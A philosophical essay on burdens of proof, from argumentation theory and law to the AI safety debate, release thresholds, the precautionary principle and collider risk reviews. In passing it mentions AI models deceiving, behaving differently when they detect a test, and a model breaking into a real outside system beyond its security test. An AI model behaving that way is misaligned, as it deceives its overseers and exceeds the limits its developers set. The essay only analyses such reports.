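# The burden of proof and the dispute over who must prove AI safe or dangerous

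## What a burden of proof is, and when shifting it is a fallacy

A burden of proof is a duty to support a claim, together with an understanding of what follows if that support isn't provided. Courts assign these burdens explicitly. Scientists, regulators and people in everyday arguments also rely on them, mostly without saying so, and many disputes that seem to be about facts are about who must provide the evidence. This is part of the dispute over the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where some people think developers must show that their systems are safe and others think critics must show that they are dangerous. Lawyers and philosophers developed the relevant theory using much more ordinary cases.

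Suppose a foreman tells a visitor that a building site is safe. When she asks why he thinks so, he tells her to prove that it isn't.

The burden of proof in this exchange has a bearer, a standard and a default. The bearer is the person who must supply the support, here the foreman, since he made the claim. The standard is how strong that support must be. A glance around might satisfy someone who wants to stand by the gate for a minute, while a teacher bringing thirty children would want an inspection report. The default is what happens if nobody proves anything, which here means the visitor stays outside. Arguments about burdens tend to focus on the bearer, but the default often matters more, because anyone content with it can win without making an argument.

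### The fallacy and the argument behind it

The foreman has committed the *onus probandi* fallacy (Latin for "burden of proving") by demanding that someone else disprove a claim he was obliged to support. Bodlović (2019), in *Presumptions, and How They Relate to Arguments from Ignorance*, follows the logician Erik Krabbe in describing the simplest form of this move. One speaker makes a claim, another asks why, and the first replies by asking why not. The reply gives no reason for the claim. It also attributes to the visitor a thesis she never advanced, since she expressed a doubt and did not say that the site was dangerous. Krabbe counts that as a straw man in addition to the shifted burden.

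The visitor may be tempted to look for hazards herself. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, repeats a warning against this from Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote on rhetoric. Whately compared it to an army that could have held its fort but marches out and loses in the open field. A visitor who starts hunting for loose planks takes on a burden of proof that belongs to the foreman. If she finds none, he will seem vindicated, although he has still offered no evidence for his claim.

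Suppose that happens, and he concludes: "You see? It's safe." Now he does have an argument, and it is an argument from ignorance, which infers that a claim is true because nobody has shown it false (or false because nobody has shown it true). Tuzet, in *On the Absence of Evidence* (2015), quotes a standard scheme for such arguments. Applied to the site, it runs:

1. If the site were dangerous, we would by now have found the danger.
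2. We have found no danger.
3. Therefore the site is not dangerous.

People usually state only the second line and the conclusion. But the conclusion depends on the first line, which needs its own evidence that somebody competent looked in the right places, using methods that would have revealed the trouble. In Bodlović's example, if experts have thoroughly examined drinking water and found no contamination, that is a decent reason to think it clean. Likewise, if an engineer has spent two days inspecting the scaffolding and trenches and found no defects, the foreman may fairly conclude that there are none. But if nobody has checked anything since last week's storm, the lack of reported defects gives him no support for that conclusion.

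Tuzet gives two bad arguments that show what goes wrong without the missing premise. One person concludes that silicone breast implants are safe because scientists have not proved them unsafe, and another concludes that they are unsafe because scientists have not proved them safe. Both premises can be true at once, but the conclusions contradict each other.

One may object that the engineer is not arguing from ignorance, because after two days she knows a good deal. Tuzet takes roughly this view. Knowing that there are no footprints in the snow differs from not knowing whether there are any, and only the former is evidence that nobody walked past. He also points out that the first premise is ambiguous. It is hard to deny if it means that a complete investigation would reveal any danger, but nobody has completed such an investigation. In practice, people use it to mean that we would already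 know of any danger, which may be false. So the conclusion is at best plausible, and how far a clean test should lower anyone's estimate of the danger depends on how often such tests miss it.

### How courts divide the work

Judges have to decide cases even when the evidence is inconclusive, so lawyers have had to settle who loses when it is. They distinguish two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. A judge decides whether a party has met it, and a party that has not may lose the issue before it reaches a jury. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides the case by the end. Prakken and Sartor, in *A logical analysis of burdens of proof*, define it as the burden that determines which party loses if the evidence is balanced.

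The burden of persuasion and the burden of producing evidence can fall on different people. *Presumptions in Legal Argumentation* (Macagno and Walton, 2012) gives the example of a murder trial in which the defendant pleads self-defence. The prosecution must persuade the jury that there was a killing, that the defendant intended it, and that it was not self-defence. But the prosecution need not refute every excuse a defendant might have had. The defendant must first produce some evidence of self-defence, though a small amount is enough. The prosecution must then rebut that evidence.

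How convincing a party must be depends on the kind of case. In most civil suits the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that one side's case is more convincing than the other's. Some civil matters require clear and convincing evidence. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt because, as Walton explains, the law treats convicting an innocent person as a graver injustice than freeing a guilty one.

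These allocations explain why some arguments from ignorance succeed in court even when no one has searched thoroughly for evidence. In one of Walton's examples, a customer says that a dry cleaner lost her dress. She has no receipt and the cleaner's books show no delivery, so the judge rules for the cleaner because she has not proved delivery. She would have committed the fallacy if she had argued that the cleaner must pay because it could not prove she had not delivered the dress. The evidence is the same for both arguments, and only the second is fallacious because the burden of proof is on her.

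However, such a ruling establishes only how a court should treat a claim. Tuzet separates this from the conclusion that the claim is true. An acquittal is a decision to treat the accused as innocent, even if the jurors privately think he is guilty.

Courts also use presumptions, which are conclusions that everyone must accept until someone brings sufficient reason against them. If a person has disappeared without explanation and nobody has heard from her for seven years, a court may presume that she is dead. (Macagno and Walton note that California's period is five years.) The long silence is the basic fact, and a rule lets the court infer her death from it. An opponent can challenge the basic fact by showing that she wrote to a cousin in the third year, or challenge the conclusion by producing evidence that she is alive now. Someone must still prove the silence, but the presumption removes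 the need to prove the death, which might be impossible.

Presumptions vary in force. Some require the opponent only to produce contrary evidence, while others require the opponent to persuade the court that the presumed fact is false. Under one classification that Macagno and Walton report, anyone challenging election returns must do so by clear and convincing evidence. Legislators choose both a presumption's force and the basic fact that triggers it, in AI statutes as in others.

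### Burdens outside the courtroom

Walton tries to explain how burdens of proof work in conversations without a judge, such as the one at the gate. He treats an argument as a dialogue with two sides, rules and a goal. He defines a burden of proof as an allocation, made in that dialogue, of how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other reasonably.

Much of the burden is assigned at the opening. Who bears it depends on what each side has undertaken to prove, the rules of the exchange, how plausible each thesis is to begin with, and special considerations, such as safety in Walton's example. A doctor facing an unclear emergency should presume that the patient's life is in danger if acting on that presumption has few drawbacks. If the visitor only doubts, the foreman has the entire burden, but if she announces that the site is a death trap, each of them must defend one of two opposed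 theses. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), a later defence of the theory, represents this opening burden as a triple: the participants, the thesis that one of them must prove or cast into doubt, and the standard of proof.

Smaller burdens then come and go as the two of them talk, often because of presumptions. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, define a presumption as a status that a claim can have, which requires anyone who rejects the claim to give reasons. Suppose the foreman shows an inspection certificate dated yesterday. People normally trust such certificates, so the claim that the site is safe now has that status, and the visitor needs a specific reason to doubt it. If she points out that a crane hit the scaffolding this morning, the foreman must answer her.

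### What formal models add

Prakken and Sartor analyse burdens with the logic of defeasible argument (argument whose conclusions new information can overturn). Besides the burdens of production and persuasion, they recognise a tactical burden, which falls at any moment on whoever would probably lose if the arguing stopped there. They would say that this tactical burden went back and forth between the two sides, and that saying the burden of proof did so confuses the two.

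In the murder trial, as Macagno and Walton retell it, the prosecution has shown killing and intent, and the defendant has produced evidence of self-defence. The prosecution now has the tactical burden, because it would probably lose if it said nothing more. When it brings a witness who contradicts the defendant's story, the tactical burden passes to the defendant. The tactical burden can shift any number of times, but the burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution, which loses if the jurors end up in reasonable doubt. On this analysis, only the tactical burden properly shifts in the normal course of a trial. However, the strongest legal presumptions do transfer the burden of persuasion, and a defendant who pleads insanity may have to prove it.

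The foreman's certificate gave the visitor a reason to respond, but it did not mean that she would lose if the matter remained unclear. People who answer one challenge and then announce that "the burden is now on you" are often claiming that the other side loses if the matter remains unclear, when they have only given it a reason to respond.

*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) presents a mathematical model that applies a proof standard to each issue separately. Later models based on it define exact conditions for meeting the legal standards. Each argument has a weight and is applicable if its premises hold and no exception blocks it. The table follows the definitions in Macagno and Walton, with invented numbers. The engineer's report supports the foreman with weight 0.8, a photograph of a loose clamp counts against him with weight 0.5,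 and the thresholds are α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.3.

| Standard | Condition | Does the foreman meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument for the claim | Yes |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Also, the strongest argument for outweighs the strongest against | Yes: 0.8 > 0.5 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Also, the strongest argument for exceeds α, and its lead exceeds β | Yes: 0.8 > 0.6 and 0.3 > 0.2 |
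| Beyond reasonable doubt | Also, the strongest argument against is below γ | No: 0.5 > 0.3 |

The figures are not measurements, because the model does not specify the thresholds and courts have often refused to put a number on reasonable doubt. The structure is still instructive. Only the strongest argument on each side counts, so ten weak reassurances do not add up to one good inspection. To meet the highest standard, the foreman has to deal with the clamp, because more support for his side would not be enough.

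### Two objections

Walton came to think that presumptions and arguments from ignorance are so closely connected that they are hard to tell apart. Both let a claim stand because nobody has overturned it, but Bodlović argues that this likeness is superficial, because a typical presumption rests on positive grounds. Tourists who follow a local's directions, for example, rely on her testimony and on the rule that people normally tell the truth. The lack of contrary evidence is merely the condition under which that reliance is reasonable, whereas in an argument from ignorance it is the reason for accepting the claim.

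There are also more ways to attack a presumption than to attack an argument from ignorance. One can argue that the directions are wrong, that the local never gave them, or that locals here like to fool tourists. Bodlović finds only two real options against an argument from ignorance, which are to produce the missing evidence or to show that the search would have missed it. Denying the premise that no evidence exists amounts to producing some. Finally, someone who relies on a presumption need not argue for it at the outset, whereas someone who argues from ignorance is offering a reason and so is trying to meet a burden.

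The point about positive grounds seems the strongest of these, and it distinguishes the foreman's certificate from his demand to "prove that it isn't". But Bodlović makes an exception for practical cases. Someone who cannot tell whether a gun is loaded should treat it as loaded, and in that case the presumption and the argument from ignorance coincide. Most decisions about safety are practical cases of this kind.

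A broader objection is that burdens of proof outside the law should never be uneven, or that they barely exist. The logician Alfred Sidgwick complained in 1884 that no authority is competent to set such rules for everyday argument. He thought that putting the burden on an opponent only meant asking for proof as a favour. Much later, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford accused Whately's successors of applying legal ideas too hastily to ordinary talk. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* replies that without some overall issue and burden, nobody could tell whether a given remark is relevant or fallacious. This reply shows why people who analyse arguments need burdens, but it less clearly shows that the people arguing are bound by them.

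The common maxims do not settle who bears the burden either. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, finds that "she who asserts must prove" could place the burden on everyone with a position, or only on whoever spoke first, whoever says something controversial, or whoever makes a positive claim. Another principle gives the burden to the party with better access to the evidence. A third gives it to the party with less reason to distort the truth, which is why a used-car buyer does well to have the car checked. These last two principles conflict in the building site example, since the foreman knows the most and also has the most to gain from a yes.

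*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster 2013) seems to offer the best resolution. It replies to the philosophers Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury, who had argued that legitimate uneven burdens are much rarer than people suppose. The paper distinguishes a burden to *possess* good reasons from a burden to *provide* them. Burdens to provide reasons are often uneven because time is short. Nobody needs to defend the remark that dinosaurs are extinct, but someone who reports cold fusion should expect questions.

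Burdens to possess reasons work differently. When people want only the truth, these burdens are always even, because any evidence that raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. They become uneven when a decision depends on the claim and one mistake would be much worse than the other. For example, a man who has come to clean the gutters should climb an unfamiliar ladder only if he has good enough evidence that it is safe. Otherwise he should stay on the ground, even if nobody has shown that the ladder is unsafe. If a fall would be 99 times as bad as clean gutters would be good, he should climb only if he is more than 99% sure the ladder is safe. But a late driver at an unexpected fork in the road needs no more evidence for turning left than for turning right, because a wrong turn either way would be equally bad.

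This also partly answers Sidgwick. The man must decide whether to climb the ladder with no authority to rule on it, and how much evidence he needs depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

### Asserting and acting

The foreman both says that the site is safe and invites people onto it. Each act creates a burden, and either burden can exist without the other.

The burden that comes with an assertion lasts only as long as the assertion does. The foreman could drop it by retracting his claim and saying he has no opinion about the site. But if he kept waving people through the gate, he would still owe them good reason to think they wouldn't get hurt, because he would still be exposing them to any dangers inside.

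The foreman must also give his reasons, not just have them, because he is exposing someone else to risk. The man with the ladder risks only his own safety, so having good reasons is enough. The visitor would be the one to fall, and she can't weigh a report that stays in the foreman's drawer.

The visitor asserts nothing by staying outside. If she tells the local paper that the site is a death trap, she has made a claim and must support it, and she cannot answer "prove that it isn't" any more than the foreman could. His failure to show that the site is safe may be reason enough to keep the gate shut, but it does not show that the site is dangerous. Similarly, a critic who says that an AI system will cause a disaster must support that claim. A company that releases the system is in the foreman's position at the gate, whether or not it has said anything about safety.

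## Who must prove that AI is dangerous, and how strong the proof must be

Sceptics who ask for proof that AI will cause a catastrophe often rely on one of three sayings from older arguments about religion and the paranormal.

### The teapot, the razor and the Sagan standard

In *Is There a God?*, Russell (1952) complained that many religious people expect sceptics to disprove religious dogmas, when believers ought to prove them. He imagined claiming that a china teapot was orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, and that it was too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody could disprove this, he wrote, but if he then said that nobody was entitled to doubt it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense.

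The journalist Christopher Hitchens was blunter in *Mommie Dearest* (2003), a column attacking the Catholic Church's beatification of Mother Teresa: "what can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." People now call this Hitchens's razor, though the quotation collection WIST cites a Latin proverb with much the same meaning. The same sentence includes the Sagan standard, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in *Broca's Brain* (1979). Sagan wanted people to judge strange ideas on their merits, with the burden of proof on whoever proposed them.

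All three sayings work against a bare assertion. If someone says that AI will kill everyone and gives no reason, his listeners can keep their existing beliefs. But if they treat his lack of a reason as evidence that AI is safe, they are arguing from ignorance. Russell avoided this mistake in the same essay, where he declined to assert that the universe has no purpose and said only that there is no evidence for one. Hitchens used evidence as well as his razor. To dispute the miracle that the Church accepted, he cited the patient's doctor, who said that she had a cyst rather than a tumour and that ordinary medicine had cured it.

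The teapot analogy seems to prove more than it does because most readers are already sure the teapot isn't there, based on what they know about teapots: people make them, and nobody has launched one towards Mars. There is no comparable reason to dismiss dangerous AI as absurd, since several companies are openly trying to build systems that surpass human abilities. The Sagan standard is ambiguous because "extraordinary" can mean either improbable or momentous. Only improbable claims need unusually strong evidence, and the fact that human extinction would be momentous does not alone make it improbable.

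### The sceptics' case

The charge that predictions of AI catastrophe are untestable closely resembles Russell's teapot argument. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for his venture capital firm a16z, Marc Andreessen (2023) asks what hypothesis the pessimists are testing and what would falsify it. He reports that they mostly answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!" Anyone who answers that way commits the *onus probandi* fallacy by shifting the burden of proof onto those who doubt the prediction.

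He has a point about vague predictions. No observation could refute the claim that AI will one day escape human control, because it could always happen later. But an untestable claim can still be true, and this one depends on narrower claims that researchers can test now. For example, they can check whether models pursue goals their developers did not intend, or behave differently when they detect a test.

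The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would take the number seriously without seeing the evidence for it. They think that the same goes for estimates of existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction), and they look for a method that could support one:

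- Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to serve in this way.
- Astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining counts of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.
- Forecasters can offer their own judgement, but their judgements differ enormously. In a tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records.

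A good record is not enough to decide which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Showing reliably that she is worse would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers throughout her career without anyone being able to tell from her scores.

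This is a strong argument against treating such numbers as measurements. It does not show that the risk is low, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not say that it does. They conclude that a government should not restrict anyone's freedom because of a belief about which reasonable people disagree, so those who want restrictions must justify the estimates behind them. In a footnote, they call this burden "asymmetric".

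The burden of proof falls on whoever acts. A government that forbids a release restricts the developer and its customers, so it owes them reasons. A developer that releases a dangerous model also owes reasons to everyone it puts at risk. The liberal principle that restrictions on freedom must be justified applies to the government's ban, but it doesn't excuse the developer from justifying the release.

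Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader, Aryeh Englander, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse. This seems right. Englander added that the same uncertainty does not show that restrictions are a good idea.

The two sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, have since described a sliding standard in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They accept that AI creates risks of misuse, but say that a government needs a stronger justification when it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. On this view, a licensing law needs more support than a request for voluntary testing. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm,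 for instance by helping hospitals find flaws in their software or by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### "AI will stay under control" is also a claim

Besides doubting that AI is dangerous, Andreessen asserts that it has no goals because it is not alive, that people control it, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. Hitchens's razor applies to these assertions too. Whether a system is alive has little bearing on whether it can do damage while pursuing an objective, and people's control of today's systems is weak evidence that they will control much more capable ones.

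In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could help to find out whether it is. They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took its orders too literally would fail early. They grant that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and manage.

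They also say that they expect AI to follow the patterns of past technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is a presumption in the sense of the previous section, and the slow spread of inventions such as factory electricity supports it. An opponent can challenge it by arguing that AI differs in a relevant way. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* does so, predicting that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop that makes past limits irrelevant. The forecasting group must support that prediction too. Both sides are making a claim, so neither can win just by finding gaps in the other's argument.

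### Whether inventors or critics go first

Disputes about pausing AI development often turn into disputes about which side must make its case first. Opponents of a pause say that inventors have rarely had to prove their technologies safe in advance. Governments restricted DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos only after people had used them widely and seen the harm. On this view, supporters of a pause must first show why AI deserves different treatment.

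Supporters reply that builders and toy makers already have to meet safety standards, and that developers know their systems best. Opponents answer that those standards grew out of decades of experience, which nobody has with advanced AI.

The practice has been common, but that is a poor defence of it, since asbestos and leaded petrol did enormous damage while people waited for evidence. But judging it only by its failures would be a mistake, because a rule strict enough to stop asbestos might also have stopped many harmless inventions.

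One compromise divides the burden into two stages. Critics must first show that a kind of technology could plausibly cause serious harm. Each developer must then show that its own system is acceptably safe. The first stage works like the burden of production on a defendant who pleads self-defence. Under this approach, a physicist's calculations could have justified safety demands on the builders of nuclear weapons before any bomb had exploded. Critics who clear the first stage have still made only a limited case, because evidence that some future AI could be dangerous is not yet evidence against a particular chatbot.

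### What evidence does to a probability

Hahn and Oaksford, the psychologists who objected to importing legal ideas into ordinary argument, would say that much of this dispute is beside the point. They treat arguments in the Bayesian way, as evidence that should raise or lower the probability of a claim. The rule for doing so is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

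The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. This ratio does not depend on who has the burden of proof. A test showing that a model helps people build weapons should raise the estimated danger equally whether a critic or the developer ran it, provided that both are equally reliable.

A bare assertion has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people make such assertions whether or not they are true, so it barely changes the odds. A claim with a one-in-a-million chance of being true needs evidence with a ratio of about a million just to reach even odds, which is what the Sagan standard amounts to. Russell's teapot had tiny odds of existing before any evidence was considered.

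This is a good account of how to weigh existing evidence, but it does not establish who should pay for the tests. Without a rule for that, there may be no evidence to weigh. The source of the evidence can also matter indirectly. If a company publishes its favorable results and withholds the others, a published favorable result is weak evidence about its model.

The formula also does not determine when a probability is low enough to act on. Hahn and Oaksford tie burdens of proof to decisions, where how bad each possible mistake would be can set a threshold.

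### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing this risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would require much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

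Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, not accept it, and let others decide what to do. Someone might use the same batch of vaccine on children or on animals, and no single threshold for accepting that it is safe would suit both. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

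Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found that scientists make such judgements much earlier in their research, when they classify their evidence. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the pollutant dioxin, disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Classifying the borderline slides as cancerous could lead to overregulation, but classifying them as harmless could mean missing a poison. People who test AI models face the same problem when they decide whether an ambiguous answer counts as deception.

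Jeffrey's advice still seems right for the last step. Testers should publish probabilities where they can, because a hospital and a games company have different things at stake. But Douglas shows that these probabilities already reflect choices about which errors to risk, so testers should disclose those choices too.

### A worked example: when to release a model

Suppose a developer must either release a model or withhold it. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss if it releases a dangerous one, and *B* the benefit lost if it withholds a safe one. The expected cost of releasing is *pL*, and the expected cost of withholding is (1 − *p*)*B*. Releasing is better when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

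*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The threshold is 1/20, or 5%, if the loss would be 19 times the benefit, and 1% if it would be 99 times the benefit. This is the reasoning behind the unfamiliar ladder in the previous section.

Suppose *p* starts at 10% and the developer runs a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test catches 80 of the dangerous ones and passes the other 20, along with all 900 safe ones. A model that passes is therefore dangerous with probability 20/920, or about 2.2%. If the test caught 20% of dangerous models instead, it would pass 80 of them, and the probability would fall only to 80/980, or about 8.2%.

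With the 5% threshold, only a clean result from the better test justifies release. With the 1% threshold, a clean result from either test is not enough. The developer would need a test that catches about 91% of dangerous models, or a second 80% test whose misses are unrelated to the first's, which would bring *p* down to about 0.4%. Repeating a test that misses the same models every time would not lower *p* any further.

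The starting estimate matters as much as the test:

| Starting *p* | After passing the 80% test | After passing the 20% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 25.5% |

With a 5% threshold, someone who starts at 1% would release the model without any test, while someone who starts at 30% would withhold it even after it passed the better test. They could agree about every test result and still disagree about the release. So when people argue over who has the burden of proof, they often actually disagree about *p* or *L*.

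Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody has sound values for these quantities, and that it is uncertain whether restricting AI would help or do harm. They therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, under a wide range of assumptions. That is sensible where such policies exist. But a developer with a finished model must either release it or not, and releasing it makes sense only if the danger is small enough relative to the benefit. Although the formula can't supply the missing values, it shows that anyone defending a release must believe this condition is met.

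### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting when serious harm is possible but uncertain. Its weak form comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement on the environment. As quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, the declaration holds that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. It doesn't specify who must prove what, and a regulator still needs some evidence of a threat and a measure worth its cost.

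The strong form reverses the burden of proof. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that the proponent of an activity should bear it, rather than the public. In the example, withholding would be the default until the developer showed that *p* was below the threshold. The strong form does not specify what that threshold should be. If officials demanded certainty, the threshold would be zero and no test could meet it, which is why opponents say that demanding proof of safety amounts to a ban.

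In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that delay has risks too. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until it is proven safe protects some patients from side effects, while others die of the disease it would have treated. If every activity that might cause serious harm must wait for proof of safety, regulation must wait too, so the strong principle forbids every option. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they focus on the dangers of the new thing and overlook the dangers of going without it.

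The best reply is that some harms are irreversible. If a society waits a year and finds that a model was safe, it has lost a year of benefits, but if it releases a model that causes a permanent catastrophe, it cannot use what it learns. Waiting lets it still choose whether to release the model, and that is worth the lost benefits. Sunstein accepts a version of this argument for catastrophic risks, but he points out that delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients.

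The reply also assumes that people learn something while they wait. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions on the most capable models can gain only a few months, because competitors and freely downloadable models soon catch up. Those months could still help if defenders use them to repair vulnerable systems. So the argument from irreversibility supports a delay with a specific purpose better than an open-ended one, unless the possible harm is so large that even a small reduction in its probability justifies waiting.

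### What the 2026 incidents prove

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. It also discusses two that came to light later, one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. How much such an incident proves depends on what the AI system did, for example whether a model broke into a real outside system when its developer meant to confine it to a security test.

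A case like that would refute the claim that AI systems always stay within the limits their developers intend, because one counterexample is enough, whoever had the burden of finding it. It would also weaken the assumption that developers can safely discover faults during testing, since the test itself would have led to the intrusion.

The break-in would mainly be evidence about whether a developer can contain the models it is testing. It would not prove that AI will cause a catastrophe. If the model was only carrying out a hacking task that people had given it, the break-in would not show that the model would seek power or resist correction. Someone who regards AI as a normal technology and someone who fears a takeover could both expect such accidents, so the likelihood ratio between those two views may be modest.

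We also can't infer much from the small number of publicly known incidents, which would be reassuring only if companies would have noticed and reported any others. LawAI warns that limits in the reporting rules may leave similar cases undisclosed.

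## What it takes to prove that a technology is safe

A developer that accepts the burden of proof still needs to know what would count as proof. Physicists faced this problem decades before AI companies did, because a few of their experiments seemed to have a tiny chance of destroying the world, and nobody could test that risk by trial and error.

### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could make the surrounding air fuse as well. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation, since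 the reaction would die out if the losses were larger. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger, and they still found that the losses were larger at every temperature.

They ended cautiously all the same. The reaction might spread in some more complicated way, they wrote, and further work was highly desirable.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their physics convincing but points out that they never estimated a probability. Yet Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high.

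If the interview is accurate, the project's own scientists assessed the danger and one of its leaders chose how much of it to accept. The work was secret, so nobody outside could object to either judgement.

### The collider reviews

Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, later raised similar fears in public. Critics suggested that the collisions might create a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself.

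In 1999, the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York asked four outside physicists to review these scenarios for its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The US Department of Energy could have stopped the collider from starting, but the head of its Office of Science approved operations on 12 August, while the panel was still at work, as Brookhaven's *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999) reports.

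*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by a panel of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, concluded that established physics ruled out a disaster. As evidence, it cited the Moon, which has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei caused by cosmic rays (fast particles from space) without turning into strange matter. The panel declined to say how much risk would be acceptable.

The reviewers wrote in their first draft that an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of catastrophe left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected. Their revised limit, under the most cautious assumptions, was one in 100,000, which would allow for an expected 60,000 deaths among the six billion people then alive. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, so the true risk might still have been zero. But an upper limit is reassuring only if it is below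 the risk that people are willing to run, and Kent calculated that existing policy on radiation hazards implied a maximum acceptable risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He wanted the acceptable risk agreed well before any experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, went through more layers of review. CERN's management requested *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), and four of the five people who wrote it were on CERN's staff. They calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC's collisions had already struck the Earth. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the two main detectors over its lifetime, so the equivalent of the whole experiment had already happened about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on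 the Sun.

This follows the scheme for arguments from ignorance. If such collisions were dangerous, we would have seen the damage, and we have not. The first premise is unusually well supported, but it has a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates moves at high speed and might pass through the Earth, while something created in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues addressed this gap by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which still exist even though they are dense enough to stop a fast, electrically neutral black hole.

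The president of CERN's Council then asked for a second opinion. Five members of an advisory body, the CERN Scientific Policy Committee, examined the work, and the full committee endorsed it in its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. The Council, which had 20 member governments (CERN, 2008), was the body that could have stopped the collider. Its minutes, *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008), show that it "took note" of the finding that there was no basis for concern. Opponents went to court in the United States, Germany and Strasbourg, but it was doubtful that any court could bind CERN, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

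CERN's review was far better than what happened at Los Alamos because anyone could read and challenge its arguments, but the reviewers did not set an acceptable level of risk either.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a problem with all such reviews. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their figure is correct only if their argument is sound. The total risk must also include the chance that it isn't:

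*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

*X* is the catastrophe and *A* means the safety argument is sound. Suppose experts calculate a risk of one in a billion, but their argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, roughly 1,000 times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

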